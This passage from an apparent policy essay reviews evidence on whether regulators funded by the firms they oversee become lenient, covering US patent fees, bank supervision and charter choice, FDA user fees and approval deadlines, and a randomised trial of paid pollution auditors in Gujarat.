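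A budget maximiser would respond to diversion the same way, since it also gains nothing from fees it can't spend. The diversion result therefore supports the idea that retained revenue influences decisions, but it doesn't show what kind of officials make them. Frakes and Wasserman rely on the score to show that, and the effects of the score and diversion are difficult to separate because the office's score was relatively high for much of the 1990s, when diversion was in force, and lower later, when diversion had mostly stopped.

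When Frakes and Wasserman put both measures into the same equation, the results became less clear. In the comparison of large and small applicants, a shortage of money still increased the bias and diversion still reduced it. In the comparison of technologies, diversion still mattered, but the estimated effect of a shortage fell by almost three-quarters and was no longer distinguishable from zero. They attribute this to the overlap between the two measures. They may well be right, but the case for a well-meaning agency still depends more on the comparison by applicant size than their summary suggests.

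The diversion result also has a weakness, because the years of strong diversion all came before the years of weak diversion. The comparison is therefore close to one between the period up to 2003 and the period after it. Anything else that led the office to treat large companies more favorably after 2003 would look like an effect of letting it keep its fees.

### Whether something else explains the gap

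The method assumes that without the reform, grant rates for the different groups would have moved in parallel. That can't be observed directly, but Frakes and Wasserman checked whether the groups were already moving apart before 1991 and found no sign of it. The check covers only a few years, because their main samples begin in 1986 for applicant size and 1987 for renewal rates. They chose these later start dates because renewal fees were new in the early 1980s and applicants were still adjusting to them.

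The delay after the reform is more troubling, because the gaps opened several years after 1991 and a longer delay leaves more time for other causes. Frakes and Wasserman suggest that the office had unusually ample funds at first because the last and largest renewal fee, due almost twelve years after a patent is granted, had just started to come in. Renewal fees rose from 26 percent of patent fee collections in fiscal year 1993 to 32 percent in 1994. A well-meaning office with plenty of money would have had no reason to change its decisions until later, so on this account the delay is evidence against the view that the office was maximising its budget. The score began its long decline in 1997, or in 1995 if the backlog includes only applications that examiners had not yet looked at. The 1995 date fits the timing of the gaps better.

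Two legal changes in the 1990s do not seem to explain the results. Courts and officials became more willing to allow patents on software and business methods, which might have helped certain profitable technologies. But the results barely changed when Frakes and Wasserman removed those technologies. An international agreement also changed the length of US patents in 1995, from 17 years after the grant to 20 years after the application. This gave some technologies longer protection than others and might have encouraged better applications in those fields. But the fee reform had a stronger effect among the technologies that stood to gain least from the new rule.

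The reform raised the price of applying, so large companies might also have stopped filing their weakest applications, which would have raised their grant rate without any favouritism. However, large companies' filings rose relative to those of small applicants after the reform, and filings also grew faster in technologies with high renewal rates. These counts don't measure the quality of applications, and companies could have filed more while also getting better at writing them.

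Another check combines the two sources of revenue. If money caused the gap between technologies, the gap should be wider among large companies, whose renewals bring in twice as much, and it was. The calculation removes the effect of any change that helped all semiconductor applications in a particular year, or all large companies, so neither can explain this result. Any other explanation would have to involve a change after 1991 that helped large companies especially in technologies where owners usually renew their patents. That may have happened, but it is a much narrower possibility than the two ruled out.

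How the pressure reached individual decisions is less certain. Managers could have passed it down, which would have been easy because the office groups examiners by technology. One former examiner recalled being encouraged to allow patents when fee income was reportedly low. Senior examiners might also have worried about the budget without any instruction. The study doesn't establish which happened or rule out other reasons to approve, such as the way the office rewards examiners for finishing cases.

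The study also does not test whether the extra patents were bad. It measures grant rates, so the claim of harm assumes that the office would otherwise have applied the right standard.

### Refusals that come back

An agency may also approve applications because refusing them makes more work. Frakes and Wasserman pointed out in *Does the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office Grant Too Many Bad Patents?* (2015) that the patent office can never finally reject an application. A rejected applicant can file again and restart the examination, while a grant ends the examiner's work on the case. At the time, the office had a backlog of more than 600,000 applications, and nearly 40 percent of them were repeat filings.

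They tested this with records of about 4.7 million applications over roughly twenty years. This time they compared technologies in which applicants had often filed again with technologies in which they seldom had, before and after the office's resources deteriorated. When the office lacked the resources for its workload, it favoured technologies with many repeat filings, including software, medical instruments and genetics. In this account, the money from a grant is a secondary benefit to the office.

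This complicates the earlier result about shortages. The financial score includes the backlog, so a year that looks short of money is also likely to have too many applications. Examiners may have approved more patents in such years to raise revenue or to reduce their caseloads. The preference for large companies over small ones is harder to explain by a wish to reduce caseloads, unless large companies file again more often. In the first study, Frakes and Wasserman found that differences in the use of one common kind of repeat filing didn't account for the results. Fees therefore remain a plausible cause, though probably not the only one.

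Frakes and Wasserman discuss abolishing both issuance and renewal fees for patents. This would remove the money an office earns from a grant, but the office would still have to do the work that follows a refusal. A licensing agency that allowed unlimited free applications after each refusal could therefore become biased towards approval even if taxpayers funded it entirely. Charging the full cost of each new review would help, provided the agency could hire people quickly enough to do the work.

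### Bank supervisors who take turns

Bank supervision is closer to safety regulation than patent examination is, because supervisors look for dangers that may not appear for years. It is also harder to study, because supervisors usually oversee the same bank continuously instead of making one decision about it, and they keep many of their judgments secret. Kisin and Manela (2014) studied fees directly in *Funding and Incentives of Regulators*, but it was still a working paper in 2017. The best-known published evidence comes from a study that was mainly about another subject.

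State-chartered US banks have both a state and a federal supervisor, and for many of these banks the two take turns doing examinations on a timetable fixed by law. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, used this rotation to compare the ratings that state and federal supervisors gave to the same bank. The timetable prevents a weak bank from choosing the examiner it expects to be more lenient. Because the comparison is within each bank, the results also don't depend on state supervisors happening to have healthier banks.

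Although the rules were identical, federal supervisors lowered ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors, who then partly reversed the reductions by raising ratings more often. Under federal supervision, banks also reported worse assets, lower returns and higher capital ratios, meaning they had more of their owners' money available to absorb losses. Switching between strict and lenient supervisors may delay action against a bank in trouble, according to the study.

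Fees might explain this difference. A state-chartered bank pays its state department for supervision, but the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Federal Reserve, which share the work, have not charged it for theirs. The more lenient supervisor is therefore the one the bank pays. A bank that dislikes its state supervisor can also apply for a national charter and stop paying the state department, which gives the department another reason to be lenient.

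In an early draft from January 2012, Agarwal and colleagues gave regulatory capture as part of the explanation for differences between states. *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* (2012), an article about the findings, reported that the researchers partly blamed state departments' reliance on bank fees. It also reported that states with more lenient supervisors had more bank failures and more banks on the federal list of problem institutions.

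*Regulatory Capture in Banking and Consequences for Financial Market Regulation*, a later summary of the work by co-author Seru, gives a different explanation. It attributes the difference to state supervisors' greater concern for the local economy and, to some extent, their more limited resources. The research found no support for corruption as the cause. A supervisor worried about local jobs may hesitate to restrict a bank that lends to half the businesses in a town, and one with too few trained examiners may miss a problem. Either could make a state department lenient even if taxpayers covered its whole budget.

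Even without corruption, fees could influence supervision, since an honest official can worry about the department's income. But comparing state and federal supervisors can't isolate the effect of fees, because the two differ in too many other ways. A better test would compare state departments that depend on bank fees to different degrees, or follow one department through a change in its funding while its staff and responsibilities stayed the same.

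Research on other supervisors shows how much distance alone can matter, though its effects vary. *Supranational supervision* found that local supervisors treated larger banks more favourably, and that central supervision removed this bias but made banks' risk models less informative. *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* (Gopalan, Kalda and Manela, 2021) found that after a US bank regulator closed some of its field offices, the banks those offices had supervised paid out more cash, borrowed more and lent more than similar banks nearby. This suggests that nearby supervisors had restrained them. Neither result is about fees, but both show that a state department's location could affect its decisions in ways that someone might mistake for the influence of money.

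Comparing countries wouldn't solve the problem either. *Who pays for banking supervision?*, a study of 90 supervisors, found that central banks were more likely to use public money for supervision, while separate financial authorities were more likely to charge the banks a levy. If the authorities that charge levies were more lenient, the cause might be the levy or any of the many other differences between a central bank and a smaller authority that does little besides supervision.

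### Choosing a regulator by choosing a charter

A patent applicant has to deal with the patent office, but an American bank can sometimes change its regulator by changing its charter, the licence that allows it to operate as a bank. A national bank pays the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), while a state bank pays its state banking department and has received federal supervision for free. State charters have generally been cheaper for banks of similar size. A regulator loses a bank's fees when the bank switches, so banks can use the threat of switching to seek lower fees, gentler supervision or both.

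Until 2011, a large mortgage lender could instead choose supervision by the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), a bureau of the US Treasury that oversaw thrifts, savings institutions that specialised in home loans. The OTS got most of its funding from assessments on those institutions, and larger institutions paid more. In March 2007, as the mortgage market was starting to fail, the OTS gained a major new payer when Countrywide, one of the country's biggest mortgage lenders, moved its bank there from the OCC.

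Washington Mutual was already the OTS's largest fee payer. A US Senate subcommittee that investigated the financial crisis reported in 2011 that the thrift had supplied 12 to 15 percent of the agency's revenue. If staffing followed income, the OTS would have lost about one employee in every seven or eight had Washington Mutual left. The subcommittee also found that OTS examiners had identified more than 500 serious deficiencies at the thrift between 2004 and 2008, but that the agency did little to make the thrift correct them. Washington Mutual collapsed in September 2008 with about $300 billion in assets, the largest bank failure in US history.

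The theory predicts this behaviour from an agency that depends on a few firms able to switch regulators. The examiners noticed the problems, so ignorance can't explain the weak response, and the agency stood to lose a great deal if its biggest payer left. But the case can't show how much of the leniency was due to fees, because the leaders of the OTS favoured light regulation anyway, and many officials outside the agency also underestimated the danger in housing. Thrifts were bound to suffer badly in a mortgage crisis because mortgages were their main business, so the number of failures alone is weak evidence about their supervisor.

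Congress treated lenders' ability to choose their regulator as part of the problem. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 abolished the OTS and divided its work among the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which took over in July 2011. A large lender could no longer pressure one federal chartering agency by threatening to move to another. But it could still seek a state charter, and the OCC, which now supervised the federal thrifts, was still funded by assessments on the institutions it supervised.

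## Studies of drug approval under user fees

The patent studies did not settle whether fees made decisions worse. Researchers can check this for drug approvals, because when an approved drug turns out to injure patients, the FDA has to add a warning or withdraw it.

### What companies pay

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, usually called PDUFA, lets the FDA charge companies for reviewing their drugs. For the fiscal year that began on 1 October 2026, the application fee is $4,600,753 if the application requires clinical data (results from tests on patients), according to *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates* from RAPS, the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society. It started at $100,000 in 1993, by the schedule in Olson's *How Have User Fees Affected the FDA?*

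The FDA earns this fee whether or not it approves the drug, but it also collects an annual program fee on approved products. That fee was $442,213 per product in fiscal year 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *FDA's Annual Prescription Drug Fees Rise to Fund Reviews and Staffing*. Ten years of program fees on one product would bring in about as much as the original application fee.

This reward for approval is weaker than it looks. One program fee is about 0.03 percent of the roughly $1.43 billion that the FDA planned to collect that year. The agency also sets a revenue target first, then calculates fee rates from the number of fees it expects to receive. Lachman Consultants' *PDUFA User Fees Announced for 2027* (2026) explains that the application fee depends on a ten-year average of fee-paying applications. For fiscal year 2027, the FDA's base revenue rose by almost 6 percent while the application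 fee fell by 1.7 percent. Lachman suggests a recent recovery in applications as one possible reason.

The FDA loses very little money by refusing a single application, but losing the whole fee programme would take away most of its funding for overseeing prescription drugs. Drug makers supplied almost three-quarters of the roughly $1.1 billion the agency spent on this work in fiscal year 2015, according to *FDA Depends on Industry Funding; Money Comes with Strings Attached* by POGO, a US watchdog group. Seven years earlier, fees had covered about half of a $680 million budget for new drug reviews.

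### What they get in return

Before 1992 the FDA had no time limit for reviewing a new drug, and both companies and patients' groups complained of delays. In the bargain that produced the Act, the industry agreed to pay for more staff in return for faster reviews. The FDA committed to reviewing standard drugs within twelve months and priority drugs, which could significantly improve on existing treatments, within six. When Congress renewed the Act in 1997, the standard limit fell to ten months. The FDA aims to decide on 90 percent of applications in time.

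The FDA can meet a review deadline by refusing a drug as well as by approving it, so the deadline doesn't directly reward approval. *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, from KFF Health News, explains that the deadline isn't legally binding either. The FDA is under pressure to meet it because the agency's power to charge fees expires every five years unless Congress renews it. Before each renewal, the agency negotiates new goals with the industry, which are set out in a commitment letter. If the FDA often missed its deadlines, it would enter those negotiations with a poor record and most of its reviewers' salaries at stake.

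### Faster reviews, and why

Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to figures cited by KFF Health News. *Approval Times for New Drugs* (Carpenter, Chernew and Smith, 2003) examined 843 applications submitted between 1977 and 2000 to see whether the source of the FDA's funding explained the change. Review times shortened by 3.3 months for every 100 additional staff. The amount of funding for staff appeared to matter much more than its source.

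The estimate of 3.3 months saved per hundred employees can't apply to unlimited hiring. The FDA's drug centre grew by about 1,350 employees between 1981 and 2005, which at that rate would have cut reviews by more than their entire 1991 length. But it is plausible that more staff shortened reviews, which suggests that taxpayers could have achieved much of the same speed by paying for the same staff. However, the study measured how long reviews took, so a change in how strictly the staff judged the drugs could have gone unnoticed.

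### Approvals in the last two months

Deadlines might affect safety by making reviewers end a review before they have resolved their doubts. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) first checked whether the deadlines changed when drugs were approved, using 1,034 new drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. They estimated a drug's chance of approval in each month it remained under review, adjusting for staffing and for differences between the largest companies.

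For priority drugs under the six-month deadline, the chance of approval reportedly rose about eightfold between the fourth and sixth months and fell almost twelvefold by the eighth. Before 1992, nothing similar happened at six months. Standard drugs provide better evidence because their deadline moved. Approvals bunched in the twelfth month while the limit was twelve months, and in the tenth month after the limit became ten. There is no obvious medical reason why reviewers would have needed exactly two months less from 1997 onward.

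The effect on safety is less certain. Carpenter and colleagues studied 337 drugs from the years after 1992, comparing those approved in the last two months before a deadline with the rest. They adjusted for the disease each drug treated, its priority status, its novelty, the company's experience and the year of submission.

Drugs approved near the deadline had 3.3 times the odds of later needing a new black-box warning, the FDA's most prominent safety label, and 6.9 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons. Withdrawals are rare, so the second estimate is imprecise. The study's standard error implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1.5 to 32. These drugs also had more safety alerts. Companies stopped selling particular doses of them somewhat more often, but that difference could have been due to chance.

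Difficult drugs may take longer to review, in which case they would cause more problems with or without a deadline. To address this, Carpenter and colleagues compared the near-deadline drugs with drugs that the FDA approved after reviews of similar length before 1992, and found the same pattern. They also matched drugs on observable characteristics. Neither check can rule out a difference that appears in the reviewers' files but not in the data.

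One proposed explanation is that reviewers run out of time for the last stages, when they consult outside experts and write the label that tells doctors how to use the drug safely. In a 2003 survey by the government's inspector general, FDA staff said they rushed to finalise labels at the end of a review. Drugs were also less likely to go before an advisory committee after the deadlines began. Among drugs reviewed under the deadlines, those approved just before the deadline seemed less likely than others to have gone before a committee, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of two calculations.

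### How many warnings were missing?

The FDA had already challenged an earlier version of this finding. In March 2008, Carpenter and two co-authors reported that 14 percent of drugs approved near a deadline later had a serious safety problem, compared with 3 percent of other drugs. FDA staff found errors in the data. Carpenter published a correction, his raw data and a 151-page memo. In the memo, he admitted leaving out four or five black-box warnings but argued that many more were missing from the FDA's records.

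KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures as 15 percent of 88 drugs near the deadline and 5 percent of 226 others, or roughly thirteen drugs against eleven. With numbers this small, a few disputed records matter a great deal. Reclassifying five of the thirteen would lower the first figure to 9 percent.

Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, the FDA economist who had written the agency's 2008 letter, replied to the 2012 study in *Time Enough for Safety*. They argued that the newer study also contained clear errors and left out obvious alternative explanations. When they corrected the data and added those factors, the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant.

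The FDA had a stake in that result, but it also knew its own records well. A non-significant result from a few dozen safety problems doesn't show that deadlines are harmless. The bunching of approvals is well established. The extra danger is plausible, but the evidence for it depends on whose list of warnings is right.

Some support for a deadline effect comes from research that does not depend on PDUFA's deadlines. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021) found that 18.6 percent of approvals in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea came in December, more than twice the 8.3 percent that an even spread would give. Approvals also rose at the ends of months and before national holidays. The drugs approved in these rushes had significantly more reported hospitalisations, life-threatening incidents and deaths. No fee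 or formal quota rewarded an approval on those dates, so Cohen and colleagues attribute the pattern to officials trying to meet internal targets. However, this also shows that approvals can be hurried for reasons unrelated to money.

### What patients gained from speed

Slow reviews also harm patients by delaying access to useful drugs. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005) used drugs' approval dates, withdrawal dates and sales to estimate the value of earlier access. It found that faster approval under the Act gave companies and patients a combined benefit of $18 billion to $31 billion, equivalent to 180,000 to 310,000 life-years. It also estimated that drugs submitted during the Act's first ten years and later withdrawn for safety reasons caused the loss of at most about 56,000 life-years.

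On these figures the Act did far more good than harm, but the gain and the loss measure different things. The gain of 180,000 to 310,000 life-years is a sum of money, including company profit, divided by $100,000 per year of life, while the loss is an estimate of years that patients actually lost.

Philipson and colleagues call their figure for the loss an extreme upper bound, because they attribute every withdrawal to the Act and assume that the withdrawn drugs helped nobody. But in one respect the figure may be far too low, because it relies on the side effects that doctors, patients and companies chose to report to the FDA, and Carpenter and colleagues describe the under-reporting in that system as massive.

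Epidemiological estimates of the heart attacks caused by the painkiller Vioxx, on sale from 1999 to 2004, imply tens of thousands of deaths. If 40,000 people each lost 16 years, the total would be 640,000 life-years, more than twice the highest estimate of the Act's benefits. An FDA official disputed those death estimates, and the agency might also have approved Vioxx under the old system. Still, the harm from one widely used drug could exceed the Act's estimated benefits, so the study doesn't establish that the Act saved lives on balance. Carpenter and colleagues accept that deadlines may have done more good than harm overall.

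Faster review came with extra staff and deadlines, so even a clear net benefit from it wouldn't show that the FDA needed to get the money from drug companies.

### Money, deadlines or the negotiating table

Fee funding, deadlines and regular negotiations with industry all began in 1992, so a later change in drug safety could come from any of them, or from better detection of side effects. *Does $760m a year of industry funding affect the FDA's drug approval process?* (Wolfe, 2014) discusses a study that found more black-box warnings and safety withdrawals after the approval process changed. Comparisons within a single period are better evidence of the cause, though each is incomplete.

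| Comparison | Did reliance on fees differ? | Did time pressure differ? | Did industry's role in setting goals differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs approved before and after 1992 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Drugs approved near a deadline and other drugs, all after 1992 | No | Yes | No |
| Drugs approved in December and in other months | No | Yes | No |

The FDA depended on fees to the same extent for every drug in the second and third comparisons, so they can separate the effect of time pressure from that of money, but they can't show the effect of depending on fees. The 2012 study also included only drugs that the FDA eventually approved, so it couldn't show whether the agency refused too few applications. No result here is comparable to the patent study's finding that an office favoured the applicants who brought in more money.

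Fees could still have an indirect effect by adding to deadline pressure, if reviewers rush because a missed target might cost the agency its funding. But a legislature can put the same pressure on a tax-funded agency. To separate the effect of fees from that of deadlines, researchers would need to compare agencies with similar deadlines and different funding sources, or study one agency that kept its deadlines while its funding source changed.

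The European Medicines Agency and Britain's medicines regulator also charge companies for their work, and the European agency has review deadlines similar to the FDA's. The December rush in the EU fits the time-pressure explanation, but comparing the European agency with the FDA can't separate the effect of deadlines from the effect of fees.

The influence of fee negotiations is even harder to measure, because they affect the rules for every drug at once and leave no unaffected group for comparison. An application fee keeps the applicant's money from influencing each decision, but an agency that must renegotiate its income with the whole industry every five years has a reason to offer terms the industry likes. Those terms can include what evidence reviewers consider and how long they have to consider it.

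The industry's bargaining power has limits. Companies can't sell a new drug without approval, so they would also suffer if the FDA lost most of its reviewers. Congress can also change the agreement, although rejecting it close to the expiry date would put the agency's funding at risk. A new licensing agency would do well to copy the application fee without the expiry date, or at least to keep the firms it regulates from negotiating its goals.

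### The renewal due in 2027

The FDA opened the latest user-fee renewal with a public meeting on 14 July 2025, according to *PDUFA VIII*, the agency's page on the process. Negotiations with companies began later that year and took 127 sessions to reach an agreement, as Orelli (2026) reports in *BIO 2026*. In an earlier round of negotiations, FDA teams held 70 meetings with industry representatives between September 2015 and January 2016, all closed to the public.

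Patient and consumer groups had a separate series of consultations. At the sixth, in April 2026, they raised concerns about public health outcomes, transparency and independent researchers' access to data, according to FDA minutes (2026). At the seventh, a half-hour meeting on 20 May, officials confirmed that the FDA had finished negotiating with industry. The number of meetings is a crude measure of influence, since many of the industry sessions dealt with technical details. But the patient and consumer groups were only commenting on an agreement that the companies were negotiating with the FDA.

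The talks covered much more than the price of a review. One session in February 2026 dealt with rare diseases, the use of patients' accounts of their experience, and ways to help companies get a decision in the first round of review. Other meetings dealt with the FDA's financial reserves, fee waivers, and whether to offer financial incentives to companies that conduct early trials in the United States, according to *PDUFA VIII*, a report by RAPS. Al-Faruque (2026), in an article also titled *PDUFA VIII*, describes "America First" fee incentives as one of the two main issues in the later talks. Such an incentive would use the fee schedule to promote domestic industry, a goal unrelated to whether a drug is safe.

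In August 2026, the FDA released the proposed commitment letter for fiscal years 2028 to 2032. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization (BIO), a trade association, endorsed the letter the same day and urged Congress to renew the programme on time. BIO (2026) described itself as a lead industry negotiator of the agreement.

The proposed PDUFA VIII commitment letter includes a discretionary, one-time extension of the FDA's target date for a decision, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026). If reviewers can use the extension when they have unresolved doubts, it could relieve some of the pressure to approve drugs just before the deadline. Researchers could also study another change in the deadline while companies continued to pay the fees.

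The FDA scheduled a public meeting on the letter for 16 September and invited written comments until 16 October 2026. Congress must then pass a new law, since the current one expires in September 2027, but it does not have to accept the agreement as written. Holland & Knight's *FDA User Fee Act Reauthorization* (2026) notes that the legislation could change the fees and how the FDA reviews drugs, and that in February the chair of the Senate health committee published his own plan for reforming the agency.

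## A randomised trial of how auditors are paid

The FDA's fees arrived together with deadlines and extra staff, so researchers have struggled to separate their effects. Economists had more control in the Indian state of Gujarat, where in 2009 and 2010 they changed the way about half the eligible factories in two industrial regions got their pollution auditors and left the other half alone. They then sent engineers to measure the pollution independently. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the trial and its results.

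### How a plant bought its own audit

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board regulates about 20,000 plants. In 1996 the state's High Court, which thought the board's inspections were failing, ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit an outside audit every year. An auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures what leaves the pipes and chimneys, and sends the board a report. Before the trial, each plant chose its own auditor, agreed a fee and paid it.

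A plant could therefore look for an auditor who would report that it met the legal limits, and could make payment depend on the report. Auditors known to be lenient would draw clients away from stricter ones. A favourable report earned the auditor the fee plus whatever that plant and others might pay in later years. If the plant and the auditor had agreed on the result beforehand, the auditor also had no reason to spend money on samples.

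Prices suggest that this was common. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300). Among plants that stayed in the old system, those that reported paying anything paid 24,000 rupees on average. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of plant in the trial, cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

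The court had tried to prevent this. Each audit team needed four members with specified degrees, and the board had to recertify it every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and an audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row. The board could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But the plant still chose and paid the auditor, and the board thought the reports so unreliable that it barely reviewed them. Industry asked the High Court to scrap the audits because the board did nothing with them.

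### Four changes at once

The trial covered all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that qualified for this kind of audit. The researchers put 233 of them into the new system and left 240 in the old one.

The researchers first stopped plants in the new system from choosing their own auditors, and instead assigned each plant an auditor at random from the certified firms that had volunteered. More firms volunteered than the trial needed, so each got a share of the plants in proportion to its number of certified teams.

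The auditor's fee became a flat 45,000 rupees, about $900, whatever the auditor reported. This covered the average cost of an audit and left a small profit. The fee came from a central pool instead of from the plant. The researchers raised the money for the pool, so the trial didn't test whether a pool would stay independent if the industry funded it and could lobby over its size.

Staff from engineering colleges then re-measured a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and tested for the same pollutants at the same places. The colleges were certified to audit only a more polluting class of plant, so they weren't competing with the auditors they checked. Auditors knew the odds of a re-check, but in the first year the researchers set no penalty for failing one.

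In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. For each pollutant, the researchers calculated

Δ = (auditor's reading − re-measured reading) / standard deviation of re-measured readings

If an auditor reported 140, the college found 200 and the standard deviation was 120, Δ would be −0.5. The researchers averaged these scores for water pollutants and for air pollutants, then gave the two averages equal weight. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. Average pay stayed at 45,000 rupees, but the most accurate group earned 50% more per audit than the least accurate.

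Duflo and colleagues argue that each part depends on the others. If nobody re-measures, an auditor can keep a higher fee or pass some of it back to the plant. If plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency remains valuable despite occasional re-checks. An auditor assigned at random can't do the work if the fee doesn't cover the cost of sampling.

### Readings just below the limit

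Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured a sample of plants in the old system, without warning their auditors. This let the researchers compare reported and actual pollution in both groups. In the table, "just below the limit" means between 75 and 100 percent of the limit.

| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings that auditors reported just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
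| Particulate readings that the colleges found just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| All pollutants: how much more often auditors than colleges reported readings just below the limit | 27 points | 9 points |
| All pollutants: how much more often auditors than colleges reported readings within the limit | 29 points | 5 points |

Under the old system, auditors reported 7 percent of particulate readings above the limit, while the colleges found 59 percent above it. If the clustering in the auditors' reports had an innocent cause, the colleges' readings would have clustered below the limit too. Plants might, for example, have spent just enough on pollution control to stay legal, or industry might have persuaded the government to set a limit that most plants could narrowly meet.

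The colleges also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Inventing a number just under the limit was apparently cheaper than measuring and documenting a very low one, so some invented readings made a plant look dirtier than it was.

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Some firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. Within the same firm, readings from plants in the new system were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance, so the change wasn't simply due to the new system attracting more honest auditors. Higher income alone probably doesn't explain it either, because a firm could have spent the extra money on better audits for all its clients.

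### Whether the plants polluted less

About six months after the last audits, the researchers surveyed pollution at 408 of the plants. Their analysis excluded plants that were also in a separate experiment with more frequent inspections. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.41. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a later account from the research network behind the trial, gives the reduction as 28 percent.

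This result is less certain than the one on false reporting. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The estimate also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. Capping the top 1 percent of readings nearly halves the estimate, to 0.11, although the researchers believe those readings were genuine because the plants had long records of violations.

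The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 points, which could be chance. The plants that cut their pollution were mostly far above the limit, and the board's records suggest they did so because it was more likely to act against them. When its inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70 percent of cases. When they found less than 1.5 times the limit, it did so in under 10 percent, so plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report.

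The researchers estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, but they call these numbers far from definitive.

### From auditors to permit agencies

The trial tested all the changes together because 473 plants were too few to test each one separately. It therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from ending plants' control over their auditors' income and how much came from checking the auditors' work.

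Some evidence suggests that checking mattered. Pay for accuracy began only in the second year, when reported pollution at plants in the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations after falling through the first year. Nothing similar happened in the old system. This comparison over time isn't randomised, so something else could have changed at the new year. Tentative evidence also suggests that auditors reported more accurately on plants in the old system after a recent re-check of one of their clients. Those plants still chose and paid their auditors, so the possibility of a re-check may improve honesty even when the conflict of interest remains.

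The trial is only indirect evidence about permit agencies. Gujarat's plants could choose among dozens of auditors, whereas a company that needs a licence usually has to deal with one agency. Gujarat's auditors were therefore probably under more pressure to please clients than most agencies are, and removing that pressure may have achieved more than it would in an agency. The auditors also only advised the board, which made the decisions, and the trial did not change the board's own income. However, the flat fee works like an application fee, and an agency could also randomly assign its own reviewers or outside testers, including private auditors of AI systems.

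Re-measurement is harder to copy, because nobody can measure whether a project's chance of causing a catastrophe was 1 percent or 1.5 percent in the way an engineer can test the same pipe again ten days later. A second review team could say only whether it agreed with the first. Paying reviewers for agreement would give them a reason to guess what the second team would conclude. Paying them according to accidents would mostly reward luck, since accidents are rare even under a lenient agency. Re-checks would work better for the repeatable parts of a review, such as laboratory tests or calculations.

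The trial also lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that the people doing the re-checks could eventually start colluding with the auditors.

### What Gujarat did next

The board made part of the experiment permanent. 3ie (2019), which helped fund the trial, reports that the board adopted random assignment and a predetermined fee. It also says that the board's leaders approved changes in 2012 and that the revised scheme of January 2015 cited the study. Since March 2015, software has assigned the auditors, so neither auditors nor officials can decide who audits a particular plant. The plants pay a fixed charge. J-PAL's account of the permanent scheme does not mention routine re-measurement or pay for accuracy.

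The board was still assigning auditors at random in 2020, according to *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020), a notice from the compliance company Simpliance. The quality of the audits is doubtful, however. India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), examined 26 audit reports from 2017 to 2019. *Other important issues*, a chapter of the CAG's 2022 report on air pollution in Gujarat, describes mismatches between the auditors' air readings and data from the board's inspections and continuous sensors. Only six of the audit reports calculated a plant's total emissions, and five of those did so incorrectly. The board hadn't raised the missing data with the auditors, and it kept the reports from the public. The CAG concluded that the scheme's purpose had been "defeated".

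That verdict doesn't show that random assignment failed, because the CAG didn't compare these reports with older ones or say how large the mismatches were. Its sample also included refineries and power stations, which are very different from the trial's textile factories. But the board was in a poor position to act on even an accurate report. The number of permits it had granted rose from about 21,000 in 2008 to 73,500 in 2020, and in 2018 the state abolished 223 of the board's posts, leaving 505.

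Other governments have copied the random assignment. The Odisha State Pollution Control Board (2017), in another Indian state, exempted medium-risk plants from routine inspection if they submitted an audit by a randomly chosen auditor. The exemption saves work, but it removes inspection data that the board could have used to check the auditors.

In August 2025 India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that require auditors to be assigned at random and leave audit fees to later guidelines. The rules also list audits done "upon assignment by the project proponent" (the company being audited) among an auditor's tasks. That clause could let companies choose their own auditors again unless the guidelines limit it. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a legal critique, argues that unclear authority and a lack of transparency could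 also damage the auditors' credibility. In March 2026 the ministry chose the National Productivity Council, a government body, to run the system for five years.

None of these reforms replicates the trial, because none kept a randomly chosen group of plants on the old system. No published trial appears to have repeated the experiment elsewhere, so the evidence for the 80 percent reduction in false reports still comes only from two regions of one state.

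### European certifiers and the PIP implants

Makers of medical devices in the European Union choose and pay their certifiers, much as Gujarat's plants did. Governments authorise organisations called notified bodies, many of them private companies, to assess the riskier devices. A manufacturer needs a certificate from a notified body before it can sell such a device, so the certificate resembles a permit more closely than a Gujarat audit does.

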